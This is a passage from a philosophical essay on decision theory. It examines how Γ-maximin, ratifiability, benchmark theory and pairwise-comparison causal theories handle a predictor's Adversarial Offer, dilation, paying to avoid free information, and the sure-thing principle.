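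An agent with precise probabilities always finds one of two such bets attractive, but that is no argument against someone who denies that her probabilities should be precise. The critic can still point to the fifty cents that cautious buyers, as a group, miss out on. This is a real cost, but a much less serious criticism than calling them irrational.

Even if the principle holds for ordinary bets, Elga's argument doesn't extend it to the Adversarial Offer. He considers only bets on matters the agent regards as independent of whether she accepts, but buying a box from the seller is evidence that the box is empty.

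### Paying not to know

Looking ahead earned the Γ-maximin buyer a dollar when the shopkeeper offered her both boxes, but in other cases it leads her to pay to avoid learning something.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. It is worth $0.50, and she buys it for $0.45. Someone has tossed the coin out of her sight. The stranger with the toothpaste and the jellyfish has also pulled another object from his bag, and she has no idea how likely it was to be toothpaste. A friend who saw both events offers to tell her only whether they match, meaning that either the coin landed heads and the object was toothpaste, or the coin landed tails and the object was something else.

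Let t be the probability of toothpaste, which has nothing to do with the coin. The probability of a match is

0.5t + 0.5(1 − t) = 0.5,

whatever t is. The probability of heads given a match is 0.5t/0.5, which is just t. Given no match, it is 1 − t. Since t can be anything from 0 to 1, either answer turns her exact probability of one half for heads into the whole range from 0 to 1. This effect is called dilation.

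The ticket's lowest value is now zero, so under Γ-maximin she sells it to the first person who offers five cents. She has lost forty cents, and she would have lost the same amount whichever answer her friend gave.

If she foresees this, she knows that hearing the answer will leave her with five cents, while not hearing it will leave her with a ticket worth fifty. So once she owns the ticket, she will pay up to 45 cents to keep her friend quiet. If she knows before buying the ticket that she can't avoid the answer or the five-cent offer, she won't buy it. Foresight saves her from the sure loss by making her avoid free information.

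A precise agent never has a reason to do this. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower her expected value, and Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain why. The information lets her choose the best act for each possible answer instead of one act for all of them, and she can always do what she would have done anyway. For example, if she thinks toothpaste is 98% likely, a match makes the ticket worth 98 cents and she keeps it. Without a match, it is worth two cents and she sells it for five. On average she has 51.5 cents instead of 50.

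Good's theorem applies to each distribution in the cautious agent's set, so it is puzzling that she would pay to avoid the answer. Bradley and Steele explain this by comparing her set to a committee. In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the proportions in each urn are unknown. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins $3 if the marble is black and loses $1 if it is white. The bet is worth $1 to someone who doesn't know which urn the coin selected. Once she learns which urn it was, the bet is worth anything from −$1 to $3, so a Γ-maximin agent turns it down. She would therefore pay any fee below $1 not to find out.

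One committee member, Mrs Black, is certain that the first urn holds all the black marbles, while another, Mr White, is certain that it holds all the white ones. Each would want to learn which urn it was if he or she could decide alone. But the committee will decide by Γ-maximin and reject the bet either way, so both agree that it is worth paying the fee not to find out.

Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but not to have imprecise beliefs. They therefore prefer maximality, which they call the non-dominated-set rule. They prove that it sometimes permits paying to avoid information but never requires it. In the urn case, maximality permits either accepting or rejecting the bet after learning the urn. Mrs Black therefore expects learning to be worth between −$0.50 and $1.50, depending on what the committee chooses. Since that range extends above the $1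 she expects from not learning, maximality doesn't require the committee to pay even a tiny fee to avoid learning.

The proof depends on leaving those later choices open. If the agent knew that she always rejects bets when the rule gives her a choice, learning would be worth nothing to her, and she would have to pay any fee below $1.

Seidenfeld compared Γ-maximin with E-admissibility in 2004, and Elga believes Seidenfeld was the first to show that Γ-maximin can require paying to avoid information. Each rule fails in one of the two cases here. E-admissibility forces a purchase from the seller, but it doesn't force the loss of forty cents, because after either answer about the coin it permits the ticket's owner to keep the ticket, which is best under some distribution in her set. Γ-maximin with a wide set of distributions forces the loss of forty cents but not the purchase, and maximality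 forces neither.

### Two games against a bookie

Grünwald and Halpern use two versions of their game against a bookie to explain why a Γ-maximin agent changes her mind after learning something. In one, the bookie must pick a distribution from her set before she makes her observation, while in the other he picks after seeing what she observes.

If the bookie has to pick first, the ticket's owner does best to choose a policy before her friend speaks.

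| Policy | Lowest value |
|---|---|
| Keep the ticket whatever the answer | $0.50 |
| Keep it only if the events match | $0.025 |
| Keep it only if they don't match | $0.025 |
| Sell it whatever the answer | $0.05 |

If the bookie picks before the answer, she should ignore the answer and keep the ticket. If he picks after it, he can make toothpaste impossible when the events match and certain when they don't. The ticket is then worthless in both cases, so she should sell it for five cents. Learning the answer can leave her worse off in this second game because the bookie also learns it before he picks. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no inconsistency, because each policy is right for its own game.

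They illustrate the difference with a forecaster who must predict whether a variable is 0 or 1. She knows that it is 1 with probability ⅔. Before predicting, she will see a signal, but she has no idea how it is related to the variable. If she chooses her policy in advance, she always predicts 1 and is right two thirds of the time. If she waits for the signal, then whatever she sees, the probability that the variable is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. She then does best to predict at random, and she is right half the time.

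The first game fits the ticket better, because no bookie hears the friend's answer and then chooses what comes out of the stranger's bag. In that game, the buyer should pick a policy and stick to it. This would prevent the loss of forty cents and the payments for silence, and she would still refuse the seller's boxes, since the Adversarial Offer involves only one choice. But after hearing the answer, she has to keep a ticket that she would sell if she applied her rule afresh. Elga's objection to binding plans applies here. A causalist would also worry that a policy chosen before a prediction can commit her to taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

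Grünwald and Halpern also describe sets of distributions for which the conflict can't arise. These sets are rectangular, a condition whose general form they take from Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines probabilities it allows for the observation with beliefs it allows after each possible result. If so, any policy that is best after the observation was also best before it.

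The ticket owner's set is not rectangular, because the probability of heads is t given a match and 1 − t given no match. Setting one determines the other. To make the set rectangular, she would have to add the missing combinations, including one in which heads is impossible after either answer. The ticket's lowest value would then be zero from the start, so she would refuse to pay 45 cents for it. This would make her consistent, but she would have to ignore her knowledge that the coin is fair.

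### Different sets for different problems

None of these drawbacks arises when the set contains only one distribution. A causalist may therefore want to use a wide set when she faces a predictor and a narrow one when she doesn't. That difference is ad hoc unless it follows from a general account of which distributions belong in a set.

If the set should match her evidence, as Borchert's argument suggests, caution doesn't make her turn down good bets when she knows the chances. She will pay a dollar for a raffle ticket with a known 50% chance of winning three dollars. But she knows less about two boxes of unknown origin than about the seller's boxes, because she at least knows how accurate the seller is. Her evidence therefore supports a wider set when nobody is predicting, though she wants a narrower one. When she learns that there is no predictor, she learns only that her choice is no evidence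 about where the money is.

Nehring's point that a robust choice may depend on the available options doesn't help either, because the agent's options can be the same whether or not someone has predicted her choice. If she relies on Grünwald and Halpern, she also can't say that worst-case reasoning is appropriate only against an opponent. They accept that in most practical situations no bookie is trying to make the agent suffer, but they still defend preparing for the worst on the ground that she knows nothing beyond her set.

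Evidential autonomy, which gave her the set of mixtures of the act-conditional distributions, offers a better account. When nobody has predicted her choice, no option changes the probabilities of the states, so the act-conditional distributions are all the same and the set contains only one. She doesn't have to switch between rules or decide whether someone counts as a predictor.

Suppose someone predicts which of the two boxes she would buy and puts the $3 in the other. If he is right half the time, each purchase is worth 50 cents. If he is right with probability α above one half, the chance that a given box is full ranges from 1 − α to α, so the set widens gradually as α rises. The lowest value of each purchase is then 2 − 3α dollars. She buys when he is right 60% of the time, since the lowest value is 20 cents, and declines when he is right more than two thirds of the time, since it is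 negative. She is still guaranteed not to make a choice with a negative evidential expectation.

This way of narrowing the set is principled, but it requires precise act-conditional probabilities. Faced with two boxes of unknown origin, she must settle on a precise probability, such as one half, that the money is in box 1. She must do the same for the next object out of the stranger's bag. She therefore has to give up the argument from unspecific evidence and accept Elga's conclusion about everything except her own choices and whatever depends on them.

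A buyer whose beliefs become precise whenever there is no predictor also loses the best-known argument for Γ-maximin, which is that it accounts for people's choices in Ellsberg's urn. It does so only if their sets of probabilities are wide. Nobody is predicting anything there, so she has a single probability for a black ball and can't have both of Ellsberg's preferences. If she keeps a wide set for the urn so that she can appeal to those preferences, she has no reason to use a narrower one for the boxes of unknown origin or the stranger's bag, so she will leave the boxes on the shelf and pay her friend to keep quiet.

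## Causal theories that use only act-conditional probabilities

The version of Γ-maximin that does least harm when nobody is predicting requires precise act-conditional probabilities. A causalist who has those may wonder why she also needs a set of distributions. Evidential decision theory uses only act-conditional probabilities and declines the Adversarial Offer, but it also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Several philosophers have tried to use the same probabilities while comparing options as a causalist does, by how much better one is than another in each state. The buyer can follow their theories without judging how likely she is to buy a box, and so without having the distribution that the proof against her requires.

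They work from the causal value that each option would have if she learned that she was going to choose a particular one:

| Supposing that she will | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | +$1.625 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | +$1.625 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Decline | +$1.625 | +$1.625 | $0 |

An evidential theorist uses only the diagonal entries, which give the value of each option assuming she chooses it. The causal theories compare values within each row, because the values in a row are calculated from the same beliefs about what is in the boxes.

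### Nothing to ratify

Ratifiability is the oldest of these comparisons. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits the idea to Richard Jeffrey, who added it to the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. A ratifiable option would have the highest value in its own row of the table, but none of the buyer's three options does.

Schwarz notes that adding ratifiability to causal decision theory as a constraint was popular in the early 1980s. Podgorski (2022), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, distinguishes two versions of this constraint, neither of which forbids buying while permitting the buyer to decline. The strict version permits only ratifiable options, which leaves her with no permissible option. The lenient version permits every option when none is ratifiable, so she may either buy or decline.

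Ratificationists can appeal to an unpredictable coin, because tossing it to choose a box would be ratifiable. But if the seller empties both boxes when he expects a toss, they must also claim that he can't predict whether the buyer will toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that anyone who claims this might as well say that Newcomb-like problems are impossible or irrelevant.

### Wedgwood's benchmark

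Wedgwood opens *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* with Gandalf telling Frodo that we don't choose the times we live in, only what to do with them. Wedgwood treats the states in a decision problem like those times. He argues that a rational agent should ignore how good one state is compared with another and consider only how the options differ within each state. Causalists agree, but Wedgwood weights the differences by act-conditional probabilities, as an evidential theorist would.

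To do this he needs a standard, or benchmark, in each state. Schwarz, in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, gives it as the average payoff of the available options in that state. An option's score is the amount by which it beats or misses the benchmark, averaged over the states with the probabilities they have if she chooses that option. In the Adversarial Offer, the comparisons are as follows:

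| | Predicted box 1 | Predicted box 2 | Predicted decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | +$0.33 | +$0.33 | +$1.33 |
| Box 1 compared with it | −$1.33 | +$1.67 | +$0.67 |
| Box 2 compared with it | +$1.67 | −$1.33 | +$0.67 |
| Declining compared with it | −$0.33 | −$0.33 | −$1.33 |

Box 1 scores

0.75 × (−1.33) + 0.125 × 1.67 + 0.125 × 0.67 ≈ −0.71,

and box 2 scores the same. Declining scores

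0.125 × (−0.33) + 0.125 × (−0.33) + 0.75 × (−1.33) ≈ −1.08.

The theory therefore tells her to buy a box, and she loses 25 cents on average.

This is surprising because the same theory recommends taking the envelope in the Frustrater. The three containers there hold a total of $140 whatever the predictor expected, so the benchmark is always $46.67, and subtracting it from every option's evidential expectation doesn't change their order. In the Adversarial Offer, the benchmark is a dollar higher when the seller expected her to decline, because he then filled both boxes. Declining is evidence that he filled both, so the theory penalizes declining for the money she leaves behind.

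The score also depends on how finely she divides her options. Suppose the shop has several doors, and leaving by each one counts as a separate way of declining. Each extra door adds another payoff of zero to the averages and brings the benchmarks closer together. With five doors she still buys, but with six the scores are −0.42 for a purchase and −0.41 for leaving, so she leaves. The number of doors hardly seems relevant to whether she should buy a box from someone who has predicted her choice.

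### The rule for two options

Barnett, Gallow and Podgorski agree about choices between two options. Write V(B | A) for the causal value of B on the supposition that the agent chooses A. She should prefer A to B if

V(A | A) − V(B | A) > V(B | B) − V(A | B).

The left side is how much better A is than B if she chooses A, and the right side is how much better B is than A if she chooses B. When both are negative, she should choose the option she would regret less.

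Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, illustrates this with a version of Death in Damascus. Death predicts whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo and waits for him there. His predictions are right for 90% of people who go to Damascus but only 60% of people who go to Aleppo. Suppose survival is worth 10. If the man goes to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 4 to him and Damascus 6, so he falls short by 2. If he goes to Damascus, Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo 9, so he falls short by 8. Under the rule, he should therefore go to Aleppo. Under orthodox causal decision theory, he should go to Damascus if he is more than 80% sure that he will go to Aleppo, but once he follows that advice, he should go to Aleppo instead. Gallow objects that the man could have foreseen what his decision would tell him about Death, so a good theory should take it into account from the start.

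Lewis accused evidential theorists of managing the news. Gallow thinks they are right to manage the news but manage the wrong kind. A choice may carry news about what the world has already provided and about how much the choice itself improves things, and he thinks only the second should count. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes improves on taking one by the same amount whatever the agent learns, so she takes both.

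In an example from Podgorski, this distinction makes the rule disagree with evidential decision theory. A predictor puts $10,000 in box A if he expects the agent to take box A. If he expects her to take box B, he puts $1,000 in box B and a million dollars in her bank account. The evidential theorist takes box B for the million. The two-option rule recommends box A, because choosing A would make her $10,000 better off than the alternative, while choosing B would make her only $1,000 better off.

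The rule also avoids some of Γ-maximin's worst results. An agent who follows it takes the friendly predictor's black box, because that box's advantage is $100 and the silver box's is $10. The woman who could sell a probably full box for 80 cents keeps it. If she keeps it, she is $1.45 better off than if she had sold it, while if she sells it, she is only five cents better off than if she had kept it.

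But suppose one of the options is a sure payoff of s. The rule then prefers A to the sure option exactly when

[V(A | A) + V(A | sure option)] / 2 > s.

For box 1 and declining, the left side is (−0.25 + 1.625)/2 = $0.6875, and s is zero. The rule prefers the box.

This is also the causal value that box 1 would have for an orthodox buyer who thought she was equally likely to buy it or decline. More generally, in any choice between two options, the rule gives the same verdict as orthodox causal decision theory with the act probabilities fixed at one half. A buyer who follows the rule need not assign any probabilities to her own acts. But she chooses as if she had a single probability distribution over the seller's predictions, so it isn't surprising that she can lose money as an orthodox buyer does.

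### From pairs to a full menu

Barnett's theory, graded ratifiability, applies the two-option rule to every pair of options and adds no further step. In the Adversarial Offer, declining means missing out on $1.625, while buying either box means missing out on $0.25. The buyer therefore prefers each box to declining, by a margin of $1.375, and is indifferent between the boxes.

In other problems, comparing options in pairs may not produce a ranking. Gallow describes three boxes, P, Q and R, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time. The predictor put $50 in R if he expected the agent to take P, $100 in Q if he expected R, and $150 in P if he expected Q. Under the two-option rule, the agent prefers P to Q by $115, Q to R by $80, and R to P by $15. Barnett accepts such circular preferences, but Gallow thinks they are irrational.

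Gallow's remedy resembles a vote-counting method that Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. The agent lists her pairwise preferences from strongest to weakest and works down the list, striking out any preference that would complete a cycle with those above it. Here she strikes out the preference for R over P and takes P. The procedure gives the same verdict however many indistinguishable copies of an option she has, so the number of doors in the shop doesn't matter.

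In the Adversarial Offer, each box ranks above declining and the boxes tie with each other. The ranking has no cycle, so Gallow's theory requires the buyer to buy a box.

Podgorski treats a decision as a tournament in which each option is matched against every other, and the overall results determine the winner. Each box wins one match and draws the other, while declining loses both. Adding up the margins gives the same order, with $1.375 for each box and −$2.75 for declining. A box therefore wins the tournament, and the buyer again loses $0.25 on average.

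Gallow's theory doesn't keep causal dominance either. He acknowledges that it can recommend a dominated option in unusual cases, and he counts this in its favour because he finds the recommendations intuitive. In one such case, the Semi-Frustrater, an agent who presses a button with her left hand would have gained $5 more by pressing the same button with her right, whatever the boxes contain. But if she presses the black button with her right hand, she does $75 worse on average than she would have done by pressing the white button with her left. If she presses the white button with her left hand, she does only $5 worse than she would have done by pressing the black button with her right. So she has a reason of strength 70 to prefer the left-handed press.

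The reason to prefer the right hand on the same button has a strength of only 10. The preferences among the four presses form a circle, with two of strength 70 and two of strength 10. If she keeps the two stronger preferences, a left-handed press ranks highest, whichever of the weaker preferences she gives up. Wedgwood's scoring gives the same result if applied to all four presses, because the benchmark is $52.50 in every state. It can respect dominance only by excluding dominated options before taking the averages.

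### Different ways of adding up

One might hope to save the buyer by combining the comparisons differently. Choosing box 1 leaves her $1.875 short of box 2 and $0.25 short of declining. Declining leaves her $1.625 short of each box. Whether declining is the better choice depends on how we combine these shortfalls:

| Measure | Buying a box | Declining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shortfall | $1.875 | $1.625 | Decline |
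| Average shortfall | $1.06 | $1.625 | Buy |

The average shortfall favours buying because a box has only one serious rival, while declining has two. The largest shortfall does not depend on the number of rivals. Wedgwood's scores are the average shortfalls multiplied by −⅔, because his benchmark includes the chosen option.

Podgorski observes that a benchmark could be the highest, lowest or average value in a row, and sees no principled reason to prefer one. He also objects that options nobody should take can affect the result. In one of his examples, a man must choose between Aleppo, where his family lives, and Damascus. Death is a nearly perfect predictor, and dying is worth 100 to the man in Aleppo and nothing in Damascus. With only these two options, he should stay in Aleppo, where he would fall short by 900 instead of 1,100. Podgorski then adds the option of going to Babylon, which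 is never better than staying in Aleppo and sometimes much worse. Measured against the average benchmark, Aleppo now falls short by 300 and Damascus by only 200, so the man should go to Damascus. Excluding dominated options first would block this example, but the exclusion would need a justification.

Using the largest shortfall gives the right verdict in the original offer, with the same figures, $1.875 and $1.625, that minimax expected regret gave with the narrow set. But the seller can reverse their order by putting $5 in the boxes and changing his pattern of errors, so the rule doesn't protect the buyer against a modified offer.

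The seller has an even simpler method that works against all these theories. Suppose he sells a single box for $10, always predicts the buyer's choice correctly, and puts $25 in the box only if he expects her to decline. If she buys, she is $10 worse off than if she had declined, but if she declines, she is $15 worse off than if she had bought. Every version agrees with the two-option rule when there are only two options, so all the theories tell her to buy, and she loses $10 every time.

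Under the orthodox theory, the buyer can at least reconsider, because once she is sure that she will buy, she thinks the box is empty and prefers to keep her money. The theories in this section already account for that and still require her to buy. The seller can make buying more attractive by promising more to people who decline, which costs him nothing because they never collect.

In the original offer, a buyer who knows that she will follow Gallow's or Wedgwood's theory on Tuesday pays the Monday opt-out fee, as an orthodox buyer does. Gerard Rothfus, in *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, argues that under the assumptions behind recent charges of inconsistency over time, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates is inconsistent. His argument makes the change of mind between Monday and Tuesday less of an objection to these theories in particular, but the buyer still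 loses the fee.

### The sure-thing principle

Gallow proves in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that theories of this kind have another drawback. Suppose someone offers you a bet that the world will end tonight, and accepting wouldn't affect whether it does. If the world ends, no money will change hands, so it makes no difference whether you accepted. You can therefore decide by supposing that the world will survive and asking whether you should accept.

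This applies a version of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle that Gallow adapts for causalists. Suppose that the agent's choice has no causal effect on whether E is true, and that A and B are equally rational on the supposition that E is false. Then A is at least as rational as B if and only if it is at least as rational on the supposition that E is true. A weaker principle applies only when A and B have the same outcome if E is false, as in the bet on the end of the world.

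Gallow calls a decision theory stable if it ranks all the options without cycles, using only the payoffs and the act-conditional probabilities. Its advice then can't change as the agent becomes more or less confident about what she will do. Gallow also assumes that an option is irrational if its best payoff is lower than the worst payoff of every alternative, and that a risk-neutral agent treats an expected dollar like a certain one. Given the second assumption, a stable theory's verdict for such an agent depends only on a table of values like the one for the Adversarial Offer. He proves that no stable theory meeting these two conditions satisfies the sure-thing principle.

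Two games, with figures we chose ourselves, show how the proof works. In both, a predictor who never errs has $10 to put in box A or box B. He normally puts it in the box he expects the agent not to take.

In the first game, there is a 20% chance, whichever box she takes, that he ignored his prediction and put the $10 in box A. If he did, A is better. If he didn't, the two boxes are symmetric, and neither choice is more rational. By the sure-thing principle, she should prefer A.

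In the second game, he never ignores his prediction, but if he expected her to take A, there is a 40% chance that he put $5 in each box. If he divided the money, both boxes pay the same. If he didn't, they are again in the same position. By the sure-thing principle, neither choice is more rational than the other. Yet both games have this table:

| Supposing that she takes | Value of box A | Value of box B |
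|---|---|---|
| Box A | $2 | $8 |
| Box B | $10 | $0 |

A stable theory that depends only on these values must give the same verdict in both games, so it violates the principle in at least one. The two-option rule prefers A in both, because taking A leaves her $6 short and taking B leaves her $10 short, so it violates the principle in the second game.

An orthodox agent can satisfy the principle because her verdict also depends on her act probabilities. In the second game, she is indifferent if she thinks she is 62.5% likely to take A. The predictor divides the money only when he expects her to take A. So if she supposes that he didn't divide it, her probability of taking A falls to 50%, and she is still indifferent.

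Gallow's second theorem shows that retreating to the weaker principle doesn't help, provided that an agent may ignore an option whose best payoff is below the worst payoff of every alternative. Imagine three boxes, A, B and C, only one of which holds $60. The probabilities are:

| Supposing that she takes | $60 in A | $60 in B | $60 in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| Box B | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
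| Box C | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

The boxes are symmetrical, so a stable theory ranks them equally. If the money is in C, A and B both pay nothing. By the weaker principle, the theory must still rank A and B equally on the supposition that the money is not in C.

On that supposition C is worth nothing, while A is worth $24, $20 or $45 and B is worth $36, $40 or $15, depending on which box she takes. A risk-neutral agent may treat these expected values as known amounts, so she can ignore C. She can then also ignore the $45 and $15, which apply only if she takes C. That leaves B worth at least $36 and A at most $24, so B is better. But under the weaker principle they were equal.

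A theory can avoid the contradiction by taking options like C into account, as the orthodox theory does. Gallow illustrates the consequences with a choice between three doors. The first pays $100, the second costs the agent $100, and the third holds $101 if a perfect predictor expected her to choose the second, and nothing otherwise. If she is nearly certain that she will choose the second door, then according to the orthodox theory she should choose the third, which will be empty if she does. Gallow thinks she should first rule out the second door and then take the $100. He concludes that we must either accept unstable advice or give up the sure-thing principle.

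### What giving up the principle costs

Without the principle, a possibility in which the agent's choice makes no difference can still change what she should do, and the seller can use this. Suppose he always predicts correctly and sells one box for a dollar. The box contains $1.50 if he predicts that the buyer will decline and nothing if he predicts that she will buy. If she buys, she will be a dollar worse off than if she had declined. If she declines, she will be 50 cents worse off than if she had bought. So under the two-option rule she should decline.

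The seller now adds a 60% chance that he has called off the sale if he predicted that she would buy. If the sale is off, she pays nothing and gets nothing whatever she does. The average shortfall from buying drops to 40 cents, while the shortfall from declining is still 50 cents, so under the rule she should now buy. Under the weaker principle, she should ignore the possibility of a cancelled sale and decline as before. Instead she buys and loses 40 cents on average, because the seller has added the chance of cancellation.

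Γ-maximin with the mixtures of act-conditional distributions is also stable in Gallow's sense and meets his two conditions, so it can't satisfy the sure-thing principle either. In the two games with $10, the lowest value of A is $2 and the lowest value of B is zero, so it recommends A in both. But it does protect a buyer from the seller. When the sale may be off, it recommends against buying the box, because buying still has a lowest expected value of −$0.40. Gallow's and Wedgwood's theories also violate the sure-thing principle, and although their advice is steadier, a buyer who follows either one still buys the box.

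Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects to that steadier advice too, on the grounds that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that an agent may always choose an option she knows to be her best. For example, if Borchert's friendly predictor never errs, an agent who is about to take the silver box can know that it holds $10 and that the black box is empty. Under the two-option rule, her choice is still irrational, because people who take the black box gain more by their choice. Podgorski mentions a possible amendment that permits both options whenever both are ratifiable and compares shortfalls only when neither is. This would permit taking the silver box, but it wouldn't help the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, where no option is ratifiable.

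Other theorists, including Solomon, have recently defended the unconditional distribution that these theories try to do without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Bacon (2022) that only causal decision theory maximises the expectation of actual value, and a proof by Nielsen (2024) that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. If Nielsen is right, cautious agents with imprecise beliefs are not the only ones with the fault of paying to avoid free information, and a causalist who moves to act-conditional probabilities can't expect to escape it.
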